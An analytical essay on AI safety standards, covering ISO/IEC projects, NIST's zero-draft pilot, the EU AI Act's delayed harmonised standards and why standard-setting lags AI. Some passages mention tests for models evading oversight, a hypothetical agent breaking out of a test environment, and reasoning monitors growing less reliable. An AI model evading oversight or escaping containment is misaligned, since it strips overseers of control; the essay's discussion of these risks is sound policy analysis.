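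Tests for loss of control, which check whether a model will evade oversight or act against its operator's limits, are at an even earlier stage. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026) describes Gealy, a co-author of the Ziosi comparison, as the leader of preliminary ISO/IEC work on the safety of AI models, systems and applications. "Preliminary" means that SC 42 is exploring the subject before voting on whether to start a full project. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. This definition helps people count incidents but does not tell developers how to test beforehand whether a model is likely to cause one.

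Published standards only partly cover the protection of model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. General information security standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 apply to weights as to any valuable file, but they do not specify how much stronger the protection should become as a model becomes more dangerous. Anthropic's framework does link security measures to capability thresholds, but it is a company policy rather than a standard.

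CAISI launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three parts: industry-led standards and American leadership in international bodies, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. The initiative may progress faster than most AI safety work because agents from different companies need to connect, so the companies have a commercial reason to agree. The same incentive could produce good connection protocols long before good limits on what an agent may do. The security work is still at the stage of agreeing on terms, and a NIST (2026) report that defines them and classifies attacks on agents is a draft, open for comments until 18 December.

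An adopted standard covers incident reporting, but only for some incidents. According to CMS, the draft of EN 18286 set deadlines of two days for critical infrastructure, ten days after a death and fifteen days in other serious cases. These follow the AI Act, whose definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, such as a death, damage to property or a violation of rights. If an agent broke out of a test environment and an engineer stopped it before it damaged anything, the near miss would be very informative, but the definition would probably exclude it. The October guidance from the three US agencies does cover incidents during training and testing, and notifying the government is one of its ten practices, but companies are free to ignore the guidance. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed sharing incident information among areas for future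 work.

ISO/IEC 42119-8, which Singapore proposed and Gealy edits, is the closest thing to an international test standard for language models. It will cover benchmarking and red teaming, and SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems* reports that it should make results easier to reproduce and compare. The project began on 12 September 2025, according to the German standards body DIN's page *Artificial intelligence*, and was still at an early stage in July 2026.

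ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* could help with several of the problems in testing language models, especially if it requires testers to report their harness and settings. Its stated scope includes safety, the interpretation of results and good documentation, but mentions no pass mark. The scope is also limited to systems that take text prompts and produce text, so testing an agent that operates a computer or sends payments would require a good deal more.

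### Whether a good process is enough

There are sensible reasons to leave detailed tests out of standards. A test written for chatbots in 2023 would have had to be redone when companies began to sell agents. ISO/IEC 42001, published that December, needed no rewriting because its general requirement to assess the risks of AI systems applies equally well to agents. Developers may also train their models to pass a detailed test and give less attention to dangers it does not cover, whereas a general duty to look for risks is not limited to particular dangers.

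But Alder's scientists might have been wrong, or reluctant to delay a launch, even though the company followed its process. A process standard works best when a company's staff already know how to recognise an unsafe product, so that most failures come from carelessness. In frontier AI, much of the difficulty is that experts disagree about how to recognise one.

The aviation limit also weakens the argument that technical change makes standards go out of date. The US aviation regulator's guidance with the one-in-a-billion figure dates from 1988, and aircraft have changed greatly since. The figure could last because it describes an acceptable outcome and leaves the design to engineers. A standard can therefore set an acceptable level of safety without going out of date. The method for showing that a product meets the limit does go out of date, and nobody has a dependable method for frontier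 AI yet.

Until someone does, a process standard could still be much stricter than 42001. It could require a developer to publish its release criteria before testing, have outside experts approve them, and hold a model back when the results are unclear. None of these rules depends on a particular technology. Under them, Alder's staff could not have settled the matter in an internal meeting.

European product law already provides for independent assessment of some high-risk systems. As Naderi and colleagues describe it, an outside body examines the provider's evidence and runs its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. For a frontier model, that body would need biologists and security experts as well as auditors, and it would have to be willing to refuse approval to a company whose paperwork was in order.

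## Why standards lag behind the technology, and when that matters

A committee would need years to publish a standard for frontier models even if it knew exactly what to require. Lag is the time between when a technology needs a standard and when a suitable one is in use. People use some of that time to find out what works, but some of it is wasted.

### Where the time goes

Somebody first has to notice the need for a standard. Experts then draft a text, a committee reaches consensus on it, and companies and national bodies adopt it. When the technology changes, the committee has to revise the text.

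A lot of time can pass before drafting begins. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but work on ISO/IEC 42119-8, the planned test standard for language models, started only in September 2025. If the project takes the usual 18 to 36 months, ISO and IEC will publish the standard between March 2027 and September 2028, roughly four to six years after ChatGPT's release. About half or more of that time passed before the project officially started. Standards experts had surely heard of language models long before 2025, so part of the wait probably came from not knowing what a good test would look like, which a faster procedure wouldn't have solved.

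Adoption can also add years to the delay. Slovenia's standards body published its copy of ISO/IEC 42001 about 29 months after the original came out, though Slovenian companies could buy the ISO text in the meantime and some may have used it. Some organisations never adopt a standard because they have little incentive to.

### How old the text in force is

Once a standard exists, its users may care less about how long it took to write than about how old its content is. Suppose a committee stops changing the content *F* months before publication and publishes a new version every *R* months, prepared in the same way. The content is *F* months old on the day it comes out and *F* + *R* months old just before the next version replaces it. Its age rises steadily in between, so the average is halfway:

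$$\frac{F + (F + R)}{2} = F + \frac{R}{2}$$

| Way of working | *F* (months) | *R* (months) | Average age | Greatest age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow committee | 12 | 60 | 42 | 72 |
| Same committee, quicker final approval | 3 | 60 | 33 | 63 |
| Same committee, yearly revisions | 12 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| Small, fast organisation | 3 | 12 | 9 | 15 |

These inputs are illustrative. Five years is a typical revision cycle, and twelve months is roughly the gap between the last call for public comments on ISO/IEC 42001 and its publication. The numbers for the fast organisation are a guess.

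Yearly revisions reduce the average age by 24 months, while quicker approval reduces it by only nine. Yet most proposals for speeding up standards focus on publishing the first version sooner. A committee that needs two years to write a text would struggle to revise it yearly, because it would have to start each version before finishing the previous one.

AI can change a good deal in much less than 42 months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. This took seven months, so even the fast organisation's text would on average predate the whole change.

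OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the agents' ability may not have doubled. But a committee writing rules for supervising agents would have to account for either change, because the rules need to fit the work people give them.

Tests can also go out of date. The evaluation organisation METR tracks abilities that could speed up AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. A test that separates strong models from weak ones today might be useless by the time a committee has approved it.

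A standard's age matters much less when its content doesn't depend on what models can do. A requirement to record who approved a release works as well after 42 months as on the first day, but a list of tasks that an agent may do unsupervised probably won't work as well by then.

### What slows committees down

Much of the evidence on the causes of delay comes from 50 interviews by Roberts and Ziosi. They spoke to people who write standards, use them or work in rival institutions, because the writers have an interest in their own institution producing more standards. One interviewee said some writers see every problem as "a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO". An ISO grant helped fund the research, though the paper mainly recommends that bodies like ISO stay away from the newest problems.

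Interviews were a sensible method, since there is little public data on who drafts standards and no public dataset on who adopts them. But interviews can't show how many months each cause adds to the delay.

The study focused on fairness in language models, a complex but fairly mature subject. When an AI system sorts job applicants into categories, engineers can already reduce bias by balancing the training data, adjusting the algorithm or correcting the results afterwards. A language model learns from a much wider range of text, and many companies build products on the same model, so a bias in it can reappear in all of those products. Users' prompts can also bring out biases. There is less agreement on how to reduce these biases, and most existing standards were written for the older kind of system.

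Roberts and Ziosi did not intend the case to represent all of AI. Fairness depends heavily on values, so a committee might more easily agree that models shouldn't help people make biological weapons. But researchers have studied bias in computer systems since at least the 1990s, and they have much less experience with tests for loss of control.

Their interviewees described four problems:

- adoption: few organisations use the standards, and many feel overwhelmed by overlapping documents from different institutions;
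- values: committees are used to settling technical questions, not moral ones;
- participation: many people with a stake in the result can't take part properly;
- speed: the technology changes faster than the committees can work.

Values and participation also affect speed. Committee members have to put their disagreements in technical terms, which is awkward when they disagree about what counts as fair treatment. One interviewee said that committees tend to discuss proper procedure instead of the ethical question itself. This may help them finish, but it leaves the ethical question to whoever applies the standard.

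Newcomers also need a long time to become comfortable in the process, which one interviewee estimated at more than 18 months. ISO projects run for 18, 24 or 36 months, so someone who joined at the start would be ready to contribute at about the time the shortest kind ended, or halfway through the longest. This is only one person's estimate, but it helps explain why experienced participants have so much influence.

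Money also affects who can take part. Another interviewee said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Small companies and countries in the Global South also have trouble taking part, and delegates from the Global South often abstain from votes. GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026) reports a related difficulty, which Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, described at an event in May 2026. Bogen said that conversations often focused so much on technical processes that other professionals could not see how their work fitted in.

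Bringing in more people can slow the process further. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees complained that new members misunderstood the procedure or reopened questions on which the committee had almost agreed. Many of these members couldn't attend regularly, so they had missed the earlier discussion. But reopening a question can be useful, for example when a newcomer from a hospital notices that a nearly finished rule wouldn't work there.

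OpenAI and several other leading developers are absent from the committee and do their governance work in faster institutions. This probably also adds to the delay, because the committee has to learn about the newest systems from people who didn't build them. Small, continuing grants, better training and more academic credit for writing standards could help academics and participants from the Global South take part. These measures would do little to bring in OpenAI, which already has enough money to participate.

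### Should standards bodies try to catch up?

Roberts and Ziosi think newer organisations should not completely replace traditional standards bodies such as ISO. This did happen with the internet, where ISO's standards had little success against those of the Internet Engineering Task Force. But internet companies needed common protocols for their products to work, whereas AI companies have weaker reasons to write a strict safety test together. Governments also already rely on the traditional bodies, which have established certification systems.

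Another option is to speed up the traditional standards bodies. Roberts and Ziosi fear this would still leave those bodies slower than a consortium or an AI safety institute, and would weaken the careful consensus behind their standards.

They therefore propose that standards bodies handle "trailing-edge" problems, where people already broadly know what good practice is, and that faster organisations write detailed specifications for "leading-edge" ones. For example, an ISO standard could require developers to test for dangerous biological knowledge using the latest specification from a recognised institute. The standard might be 42 months old on average, but the test would be only nine months old if the institute worked like the fast organisation in the table.

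This would require close cooperation, which exists only in part. MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, have formal links with ISO/IEC's AI committees, but links with AI safety institutes appear weak. Control over the test is also a problem. If the institute can change the test without asking the committee, the committee has approved a requirement whose future content it hasn't seen, but requiring approval for every change would remove much of the speed.

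A late standard can still be useful. Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's work on AI standards, pointed out at the same May event that "old AI systems have not gone away". Dunietz said most organisations were still deploying predictive systems, and the standards community had barely worked out how to evaluate those. A good standard for hiring software would help many people even if it arrived ten years after the software.

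An early standard may lock in bad practice. Suppose that in 2025 a committee had required developers to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The UK's AI Security Institute found that such monitoring has since become less reliable. A developer could have kept passing its audits with a weakening safeguard, and would have had little reason to pay for a better one.

The longer such a mistake goes uncorrected, the more damage it does. If someone finds a fault at a random point in a five-year revision cycle, the next version is on average 30 months away. With yearly revisions, the average wait is six months. Committees can start a revision early, but companies that have built their procedures around the old text may resist the change. An organisation that revises quickly can therefore justify publishing earlier than one that revises slowly.

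It is often hard to tell whether a subject is ready for standards. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), a set of slides from March, puts testing methods and metrics among the subjects that urgently need standards and are ready for them, while datasets for testing need more scientific work and explainability needs major foundational work. But in its *Outline* for a proposed testing standard, NIST moved specific methods to an appendix, partly because some weren't mature enough. Both judgements could be right, since a test for a system that sorts images is much more settled than one for an agent. They suggest that committees should judge the readiness of each method separately rather than of "AI testing" as a whole.

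A more serious objection to the trailing-edge approach is that the gravest risks lie at the leading edge, and waiting for practice to settle is a poor strategy when the first failure could be catastrophic. Biased hiring software harms people, but others can often detect the harm, compensate some of the victims and fix the software. If a model helped someone release a dangerous pathogen, a good standard two years later would come too late to prevent the harm.

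Roberts and Ziosi still want rules for these risks, but they would give the detailed work to consortia and AI safety institutes. The objection is therefore strongest if those organisations' tests are weak or developers ignore the tests. The interviews about fairness provide little evidence on either point. A slow general standard seems acceptable as long as someone keeps the tests that support it up to date and someone else can insist that developers use them. Lag also matters more when a law depends on an unfinished standard, as the EU's AI Act does.

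### Faster routes

Standards bodies have their own shortcuts. In ISO/IEC's fast-track procedure, a national body or a partner organisation submits an existing document, and voting starts at the enquiry stage. ISO/IEC 42001 took almost forty months, including more than two years on the stages before enquiry. A document that skipped those stages might become a standard in about a year, although writing it would already have taken time.

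The Publicly Available Specification (PAS) procedure lets an outside organisation submit its own specification to ISO/IEC for approval. Roberts and Ziosi warn that this involves less rigorous scrutiny, which makes it easier for companies to shape the standard in their own interests. Suppose a group of AI developers submitted its own test for dangerous biological knowledge. National standards bodies could comment and vote, but only on a finished text, and many of the people qualified to find its weaknesses might work for the companies that wrote it.

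| Route | Time saved | Scrutiny lost |
|---|---|---|
| Fast track | Most of the drafting and committee stages | Experts on the committee have less chance to rework the text |
| PAS | Most of the same stages, with an outside organisation doing the writing | As above, and the writer may have products to protect |
| NIST zero draft | Possibly some drafting and debate | Little, since the normal process follows, but NIST frames the first version |
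| Consortium specification | The whole formal process | Outsiders may have no vote, and companies may prefer tests they can pass |
| AI safety institute specification | The whole formal process | One government decides, even if it invites comments |

The loss of scrutiny from these shortcuts is riskier for safety standards, which people are most impatient to have, than for connection standards. If a fast-tracked protocol for connecting AI agents has a serious mistake, the agents fail to connect and engineers soon notice. A mistake that makes a safety test too lenient is harder to notice, because unsafe systems pass the test just as safe ones do.

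Consortia and AI safety institutes save the most time because they can revise a document without a vote of national bodies. They also work more closely with frontier developers, so they are likely to learn about new problems sooner. This helps them find out how a model behaves, but is less useful for deciding how strict its test should be. If there are several such organisations, companies may also be able to choose the rules they like best.

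### How NIST's zero drafts fared in 2026

Zero drafts are an attempt to save time without giving up the normal process. NIST announced the pilot in March 2025 to speed up AI standards and involve more people in writing them. For each subject, the agency publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a full draft and revises it. It then submits the draft to a standards body as a proposal, which the committee can change. NIST initially offered four subjects and took up two of them, documentation and testing.

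The first full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), came out on 30 July 2026, almost 17 months after the pilot began. It gives organisations templates for describing their models and datasets to the public. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), the templates are meant to make these descriptions consistent and comparable, and should be particularly useful to organisations that lack the resources to develop their own. NIST took comments until 16 September and said the next revision might be the last. At the end of July, it had not yet submitted a draft to a standards body, and the testing document was still an outline.

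If NIST submitted the documentation draft at the end of 2026 and the standards body took 18 months, the shortest of ISO's usual times, the standard would come out in mid-2028, about 40 months after the pilot began. ISO/IEC 42001 took almost as long from project approval to publication. The comparison is a little unfair to the pilot, because its 40 months include setting it up and choosing its subjects, while the count for 42001 leaves out the work before approval. A thorough draft might also get through a committee in less than 18 months. But there is no evidence so far of a large gain in speed, and *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz's 2026 slides on the pilot, still treats whether it can speed things up as an open question.

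The pilot may have done better at giving people an early say, since anyone could comment by email or offer to host a listening session. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, praised the process as inclusive, which is encouraging, but business groups already have a strong voice in standards. Some civil society representatives told Roberts and Ziosi that such efforts, including an earlier one by the AI Standards Hub, would not give them meaningful influence unless they could participate fully in the committees.

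The testing draft will be of limited help with frontier models even when it is finished, because NIST plans a general framework for organising tests and does not intend to focus on specific methods. This is reasonable for a document that a committee may not revise for five years, but it leaves out the part developers find hardest.

NIST has meanwhile published more specific material as its own voluntary guidance. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* reports on a draft about automated benchmark tests for language models, with comments due by the end of March 2026. In August, NIST released a draft framework to help organisations build evaluations that suit their own aims, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. The November draft, on how much extra ability people gain from using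 AI, is open for comments until 22 February, according to NIST.

All three were drafts for comment, so they don't prove that NIST can finish a document quickly. But they suggest that publishing detailed advice under its own name is easier for an agency than preparing a text for a committee. This is close to the division of labour that Roberts and Ziosi recommend, except that no international standard yet requires developers to use the advice. If one did, other countries would have to accept a test that the US government could rewrite.

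## The European AI Act: a law that had to wait for its standards

When the European Union passed the AI Act in 2024, legislators left much of the technical detail to standards that nobody had finished writing. The Act's duties for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, were due to apply from August 2026. The standards were not ready in time, and in July 2026 legislators postponed the duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

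### From request to presumption of conformity

EU product law has followed the same plan since 1985. A law sets "essential requirements" in general terms, for example that a system must be accurate enough for its purpose, and experts put the technical details into a harmonised standard. This takes seven steps:

1. The European Commission sends the standards bodies a request that lists the legal requirements to cover and gives a deadline.
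2. Experts from national standards bodies draft the text. For AI, they do this in JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC.
3. The draft goes out for public enquiry. National bodies vote on it, and anyone with an interest can comment.
4. The drafters revise the text, and the national bodies hold a formal vote on the result.
5. The Commission checks whether the standard fits the law.
6. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, with an annex that matches its clauses to the legal requirements.
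7. A company that follows the cited standard gains a presumption of conformity, so authorities must assume that it meets the requirements in the annex.

For the fifth step, the European Commission told the EU's ombudsman in February 2026 that its staff would use a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Among other things, tests must be reproducible and the wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices. Requirements should also concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. That criterion fits awkwardly with EN 18286, the quality management standard, though the Act itself requires providers to have a quality management system.

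The presumption matters most in a dispute. Suppose that Alder, the imaginary developer with a tool for ranking job applicants, follows a cited standard on data quality, and a national authority suspects that the training data were poor. As the European Commission explains, the authority then has to prove that the tool breaks the law. Without the standard, Alder would have to show that its data meet the Act's general wording. But if a member state or the European Parliament formally objects to a standard, the Commission may restrict or withdraw the citation.

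Alder can still sell its tool if no harmonised standard exists. It may use its own methods, an international standard or an unfinished draft, and explain in its technical documentation how these satisfy the Act. But Alder can't be sure an authority will agree, and authorities in two countries might reach different conclusions. Alder would assess its own hiring tool with or without a standard. The lack of one would hurt a maker of facial recognition systems more, because the Act lets makers of remote biometric systems avoid an outside assessment only if they apply harmonised standards or common specifications, which the Commission can write itself as a substitute.

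### How the timetable slipped

The Commission sent its first request in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. In June 2025, the Commission updated the request and extended the deadline to August, but they missed that too, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main changes. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then give final comments. If a draft did well in the public enquiry, it would skip the formal vote. The boards wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

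Skipping the final vote probably saves a few months, but the first version may be published with a known mistake. Normally, if a national body points out a mistake during the enquiry, the drafters can fix it before the vote. Under the package, they deal with such comments in the next version. JTC 21 is supposed to start on that version immediately after publication. If it does, the harm may be small, but a company that builds its procedures around the first version may have to change them soon afterwards.

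In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the AI Act itself through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties for high-risk systems would have begun six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Legislators dropped the link to the Commission's confirmation and made the latest dates fixed.

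The European Parliament and Council adopted the result, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, on 8 July 2026. It postponed duties for systems in sensitive uses such as hiring by sixteen months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed duties for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, by a year, to 2 August 2028. The Regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the old dates. A company preparing on time for that date would have done most of its work before the delay was certain.

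The first standard arrived just after the postponement. CEN-CENELEC adopted EN 18286:2026 on 12 July, and the Commission's decision to cite it appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The citation made EN 18286 the first harmonised standard for AI, about 41 months after the original request.

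### What is still missing in December 2026

The Commission requested standards in ten areas, and EN 18286 covers one of them. The other nine are:

- risk management;
- data quality and governance;
- record keeping through logs;
- information for users;
- human oversight;
- accuracy;
- robustness;
- cybersecurity;
- conformity assessment.

European Parliament Research found that all the remaining standards were still in development in October, and no second citation seems to have followed by early December. They are not all at the same stage. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026), a sales page for the standard on logging, offers a draft dated July 2026. (The "pr" in the number marks a draft.)

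For now, Alder can claim a presumption of conformity for its quality management system but not for its hiring tool's accuracy or the quality of its data.

The new dates may also leave companies little time to adapt. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, reported in *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* that several standards would arrive only by April 2027. If the Commission took three months to assess and cite them, as it did with EN 18286, companies would have them in July, less than five months before the December deadline. The original timetable would have given companies about fifteen months between the delivery of the standards and the start of the duties, minus the time for the Commission's assessment.

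Beyond these nine areas, the European Parliament and Council want the Commission to request further standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and another product law, such as makers of medical devices. These standards should build on the harmonised AI standards, so the experts can't finish them until the first set is done. They are meant to help companies meet duties that begin in August 2028.

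None of this specifically covers frontier models. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models and had instead pointed their developers to a voluntary code of practice.

### Why the drafting took so long

The simplest explanation is that the task was large and new. The experts had to turn a broad law into technical requirements in ten areas at once, and at first the law could still change. Legislators agreed on most of the text some months before the AI Act was published in the Official Journal in July 2024, which was fourteen months into the 23 that the first request allowed.

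They also had less existing material to use than it might seem. The European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for presumption of conformity, partly because it defines risk differently from the AI Act. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, so poor sales count as a risk. In the AI Act, risk means possible harm to people's health, safety or rights. A company could therefore manage risks to its objectives very well and still neglect risks to people.

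Others blame the consensus rules, which are hard to satisfy in a committee with as many participants as JTC 21. The technical boards evidently thought this was part of the problem, since they gave the six drafts to a small group. Another possible cause is a lack of resources. Organisations that represent consumers, workers and small companies told the Commission that long projects and the cost of taking part made it hard for them to contribute. The EU gives four such organisations a total of about €4.2 million a year, which has to cover all their work on standards, not just AI. The boards mentioned no extra money or staff in their October 2025 announcement.

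The experts also struggled to settle what the standards should look like. In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen Commission officials and scientists reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the level of technical detail, the structure and scope of the standards, and how they fitted together. Problems this basic, so close to the deadline, suggest that the formal votes were not the main cause of the delay, since the drafts would not have been ready even without voting.

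The order in which the standards are appearing also supports the first explanation. Quality management came first, and experts could borrow more from decades of practice in other industries there than in any other area. Good organisation within the working group can't be the whole reason, because the same JTC 21 group is responsible for risk management and conformity assessment, and neither has a cited standard yet. But this is only one finished standard, and the project may have had other advantages. The explanation will look weaker if the accuracy and cybersecurity standards arrive before the one for risk management.

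### Two readings of the postponement

In the preamble to the Regulation, the legislators attribute the postponement to late standards, missing guidance and the slow creation of national authorities, and warn that keeping the old date could have raised costs significantly. Some governments had already called for a freeze on parts of the Act until standards were available. Without the postponement, companies would have paid lawyers and consultants to guess what the law required, then paid again when the standards came out. In countries without a functioning authority, nobody would have checked whether they complied.

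A less generous reading is that private organisations in effect set the date of a public law. The Commission's original proposal nearly made this official by tying the date partly to when the standards were ready. The fixed dates give some control back to legislators, who will face the same choice again if the standards are still missing in the autumn of 2027. The standards bodies pay no fine for missing a deadline, and some companies that help to write the standards may benefit from a later date. This is an incentive to work slowly, though it doesn't show that anyone did.

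Realism justifies delaying some of the duties better than others. It is hard to know how accurate a hiring tool must be without an agreed way to measure accuracy. But with only the Act to guide it, a competent company could probably have kept logs, written clear instructions for employers and appointed someone to review the tool's decisions. Legislators could have started those duties in August 2026 and postponed the rest. Instead, they postponed all the high-risk duties together. This was simpler and avoided arguments about which duties depended on a standard, but it also delayed protections that didn't need one.

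The delay may also last beyond the new dates for some systems. The duties generally don't apply to a type of system already on the market when they begin, unless its design changes significantly. If Alder launches its hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the tool after December without meeting the high-risk requirements until it makes such a change. Under the old dates, the tool would have had to comply from launch. The exemption will matter less for products built on language models, which developers change often, than for software that stays the same for years.

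The postponement also fails to satisfy critics who think the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels has only gained time. On this view, a later date doesn't make the requirements less excessive. The objection is partly right, because the postponement leaves most of them in place. But waiting for a standard does reduce the burden if the standard makes a duty clearer and cheaper to meet.

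### Who writes the standards, and who can watch

Standards can hold up a law and help decide what it means in practice, so it matters who writes them. Hennessy and Mügge, political scientists at the University of Amsterdam, describe this as a dilemma for the EU. It has strong reasons to leave detailed technical rules to private bodies, but the rules are so political that it needs to keep control of them.

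Some of the experts writing the standards protested against the shortened procedure of October 2025, which gave much of the remaining drafting to a few people, while the other working group members could only comment on the result. CEN-CENELEC replied to such concerns that the measures were temporary and that the public enquiry would stay open to everyone. This answers the worry that outsiders would lose their say, but it is less reassuring for an expert who has worked on a draft for two years and now sees a small group finish it.

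Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argued more broadly that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards and that the public couldn't see who was taking part. In July 2025, it complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and make minutes and working documents public.

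The European Commission disputed the claim that industry was dominant. It cited a survey of JTC 21's working groups in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the participants. It also argued that industry has a legitimate central role, because companies have the technical knowledge and will have to use the standards.

The survey doesn't settle how much influence companies have. The Commission said it had no official statistics, and the committee's membership list doesn't show where people work. An "independent" expert might be a consultant with clients in the industry. A headcount also doesn't measure influence, since large companies can pay people to work on standards full time. Corporate Europe Observatory may be wrong about the extent of corporate influence, but it also complained, correctly, that outsiders can't easily check.

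The secrecy is partly deliberate. Under CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct, participants may not reveal who said what without permission, and the organisation doesn't release working documents to the public. Experts may speak more freely under these rules, and standards bodies have a financial reason to withhold drafts because they sell the finished texts. But the rules also make it hard to tell whether the small drafting group represents a wide range of interests.

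Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice strengthened the complaint. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute over crushed rock, the court held that harmonised standards are part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), which concerned toy safety, it found an overriding public interest in disclosing such standards. The Commission replied that a text becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, so drafts and minutes can stay confidential. This may hold as a legal argument, but once the Commission has cited a standard, the public can no longer influence that version.

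In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho noted that the court's 2024 ruling took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

She closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the summary of the decision (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and gave the standards a meaningful review before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more openness and made several suggestions. She made this request the headline of her announcement two days later (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

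The outcome seems fair on the evidence. The Commission had seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21, had reviewed every draft at least once and had rejected an international standard that didn't fit the law, so it was not simply approving whatever the committee produced. But an official who checks a draft against the law may not notice that a requirement suits one company's product. A public list of affiliations would help others notice, and would take little effort. The Ombudsman can't force the Commission to follow her suggestions, and the Commission has limited power over private organisations, though it funds some of their work.

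### Ways to avoid another postponement

If the standards bodies fail to deliver adequate standards on time, the AI Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications, which are its own technical rules for meeting the Act. The Commission also plans interim guidance, according to CADE, which cites documents that the news outlet Euractiv had seen. These options differ mainly in their legal effect.

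| | Harmonised standard | Common specifications | Interim guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Experts in CEN-CENELEC | Commission | Commission |
| Presumption of conformity | Yes, once cited | Yes | No |
| If a provider chooses another method | It must show that it meets the Act | It must justify its method as at least equivalent | It must show that it meets the Act |

The Commission could respond to the missed deadline with common specifications, but in February 2026 it said it was not planning any "at this stage". It preferred to support JTC 21 and said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. One reason for caution is that the Commission would face the same technical problems as the committee. Its officials would have to decide how to measure the accuracy of a hiring tool, with less help from the people who build such tools. They could decide faster, since they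 wouldn't need consensus in JTC 21, but speed is less useful if there is no good test to adopt.

The case for using common specifications selectively is stronger. The Commission could write them for duties where the experts broadly agree on the content and only the procedure is slow, which may be true of logging. The threat alone might encourage the committee to finish. However, companies might adapt to the Commission's text and then have to adapt again when a harmonised standard replaces it.

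Guidance is easier to produce and correct. It would tell Alder how the Commission reads the law, which is useful if Alder would otherwise rely on a consultant's guess. But it wouldn't shift the burden of proof, and a national authority or a court could disagree with it. Guidance may be enough for a large company with its own lawyers, but it is less likely to be enough for a small one that wants a clear list of things to do.

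A more general reform, proposed in October 2026, would cut the average time for making a European standard from six years to four. This would help many industries, but it would not have kept the AI Act on schedule. The Commission sent its first request for standards 39 months before the high-risk duties were due to begin, so standards that took four years from that request would still have arrived nine months late, and EN 18286 was late even though it took less than four years.

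If standards take four years to write, the Commission would have to request them well before legislators agree on the law to have them ready when it starts to apply. It tried a milder version of this in 2023, and the experts spent much of their time working from a draft of the law. Alternatively, legislators could allow more time between passing a law and applying it. The AI Act allowed two years for most high-risk systems, and four would be a long time to leave a fast-moving technology without rules that legislators have already decided it needs.

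## What it means for a standard to bind

A standard's binding force is how strongly it constrains those it addresses, whether through law, contract, the market or reputation. It comes in degrees and doesn't require a legal duty. EN 18286, for example, remained voluntary after the European Commission cited it in October 2026, but companies now have more reason to follow it because those that ignore it give up a presumption of conformity.

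### Obligation, precision and delegation

A way to describe these degrees comes from the study of international relations. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, use three dimensions:

- obligation: whether a rule legally binds people, so that they answer for their conduct under legal procedures;
- precision: whether the rule defines unambiguously what it requires, allows or forbids;
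- delegation: whether third parties have authority to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

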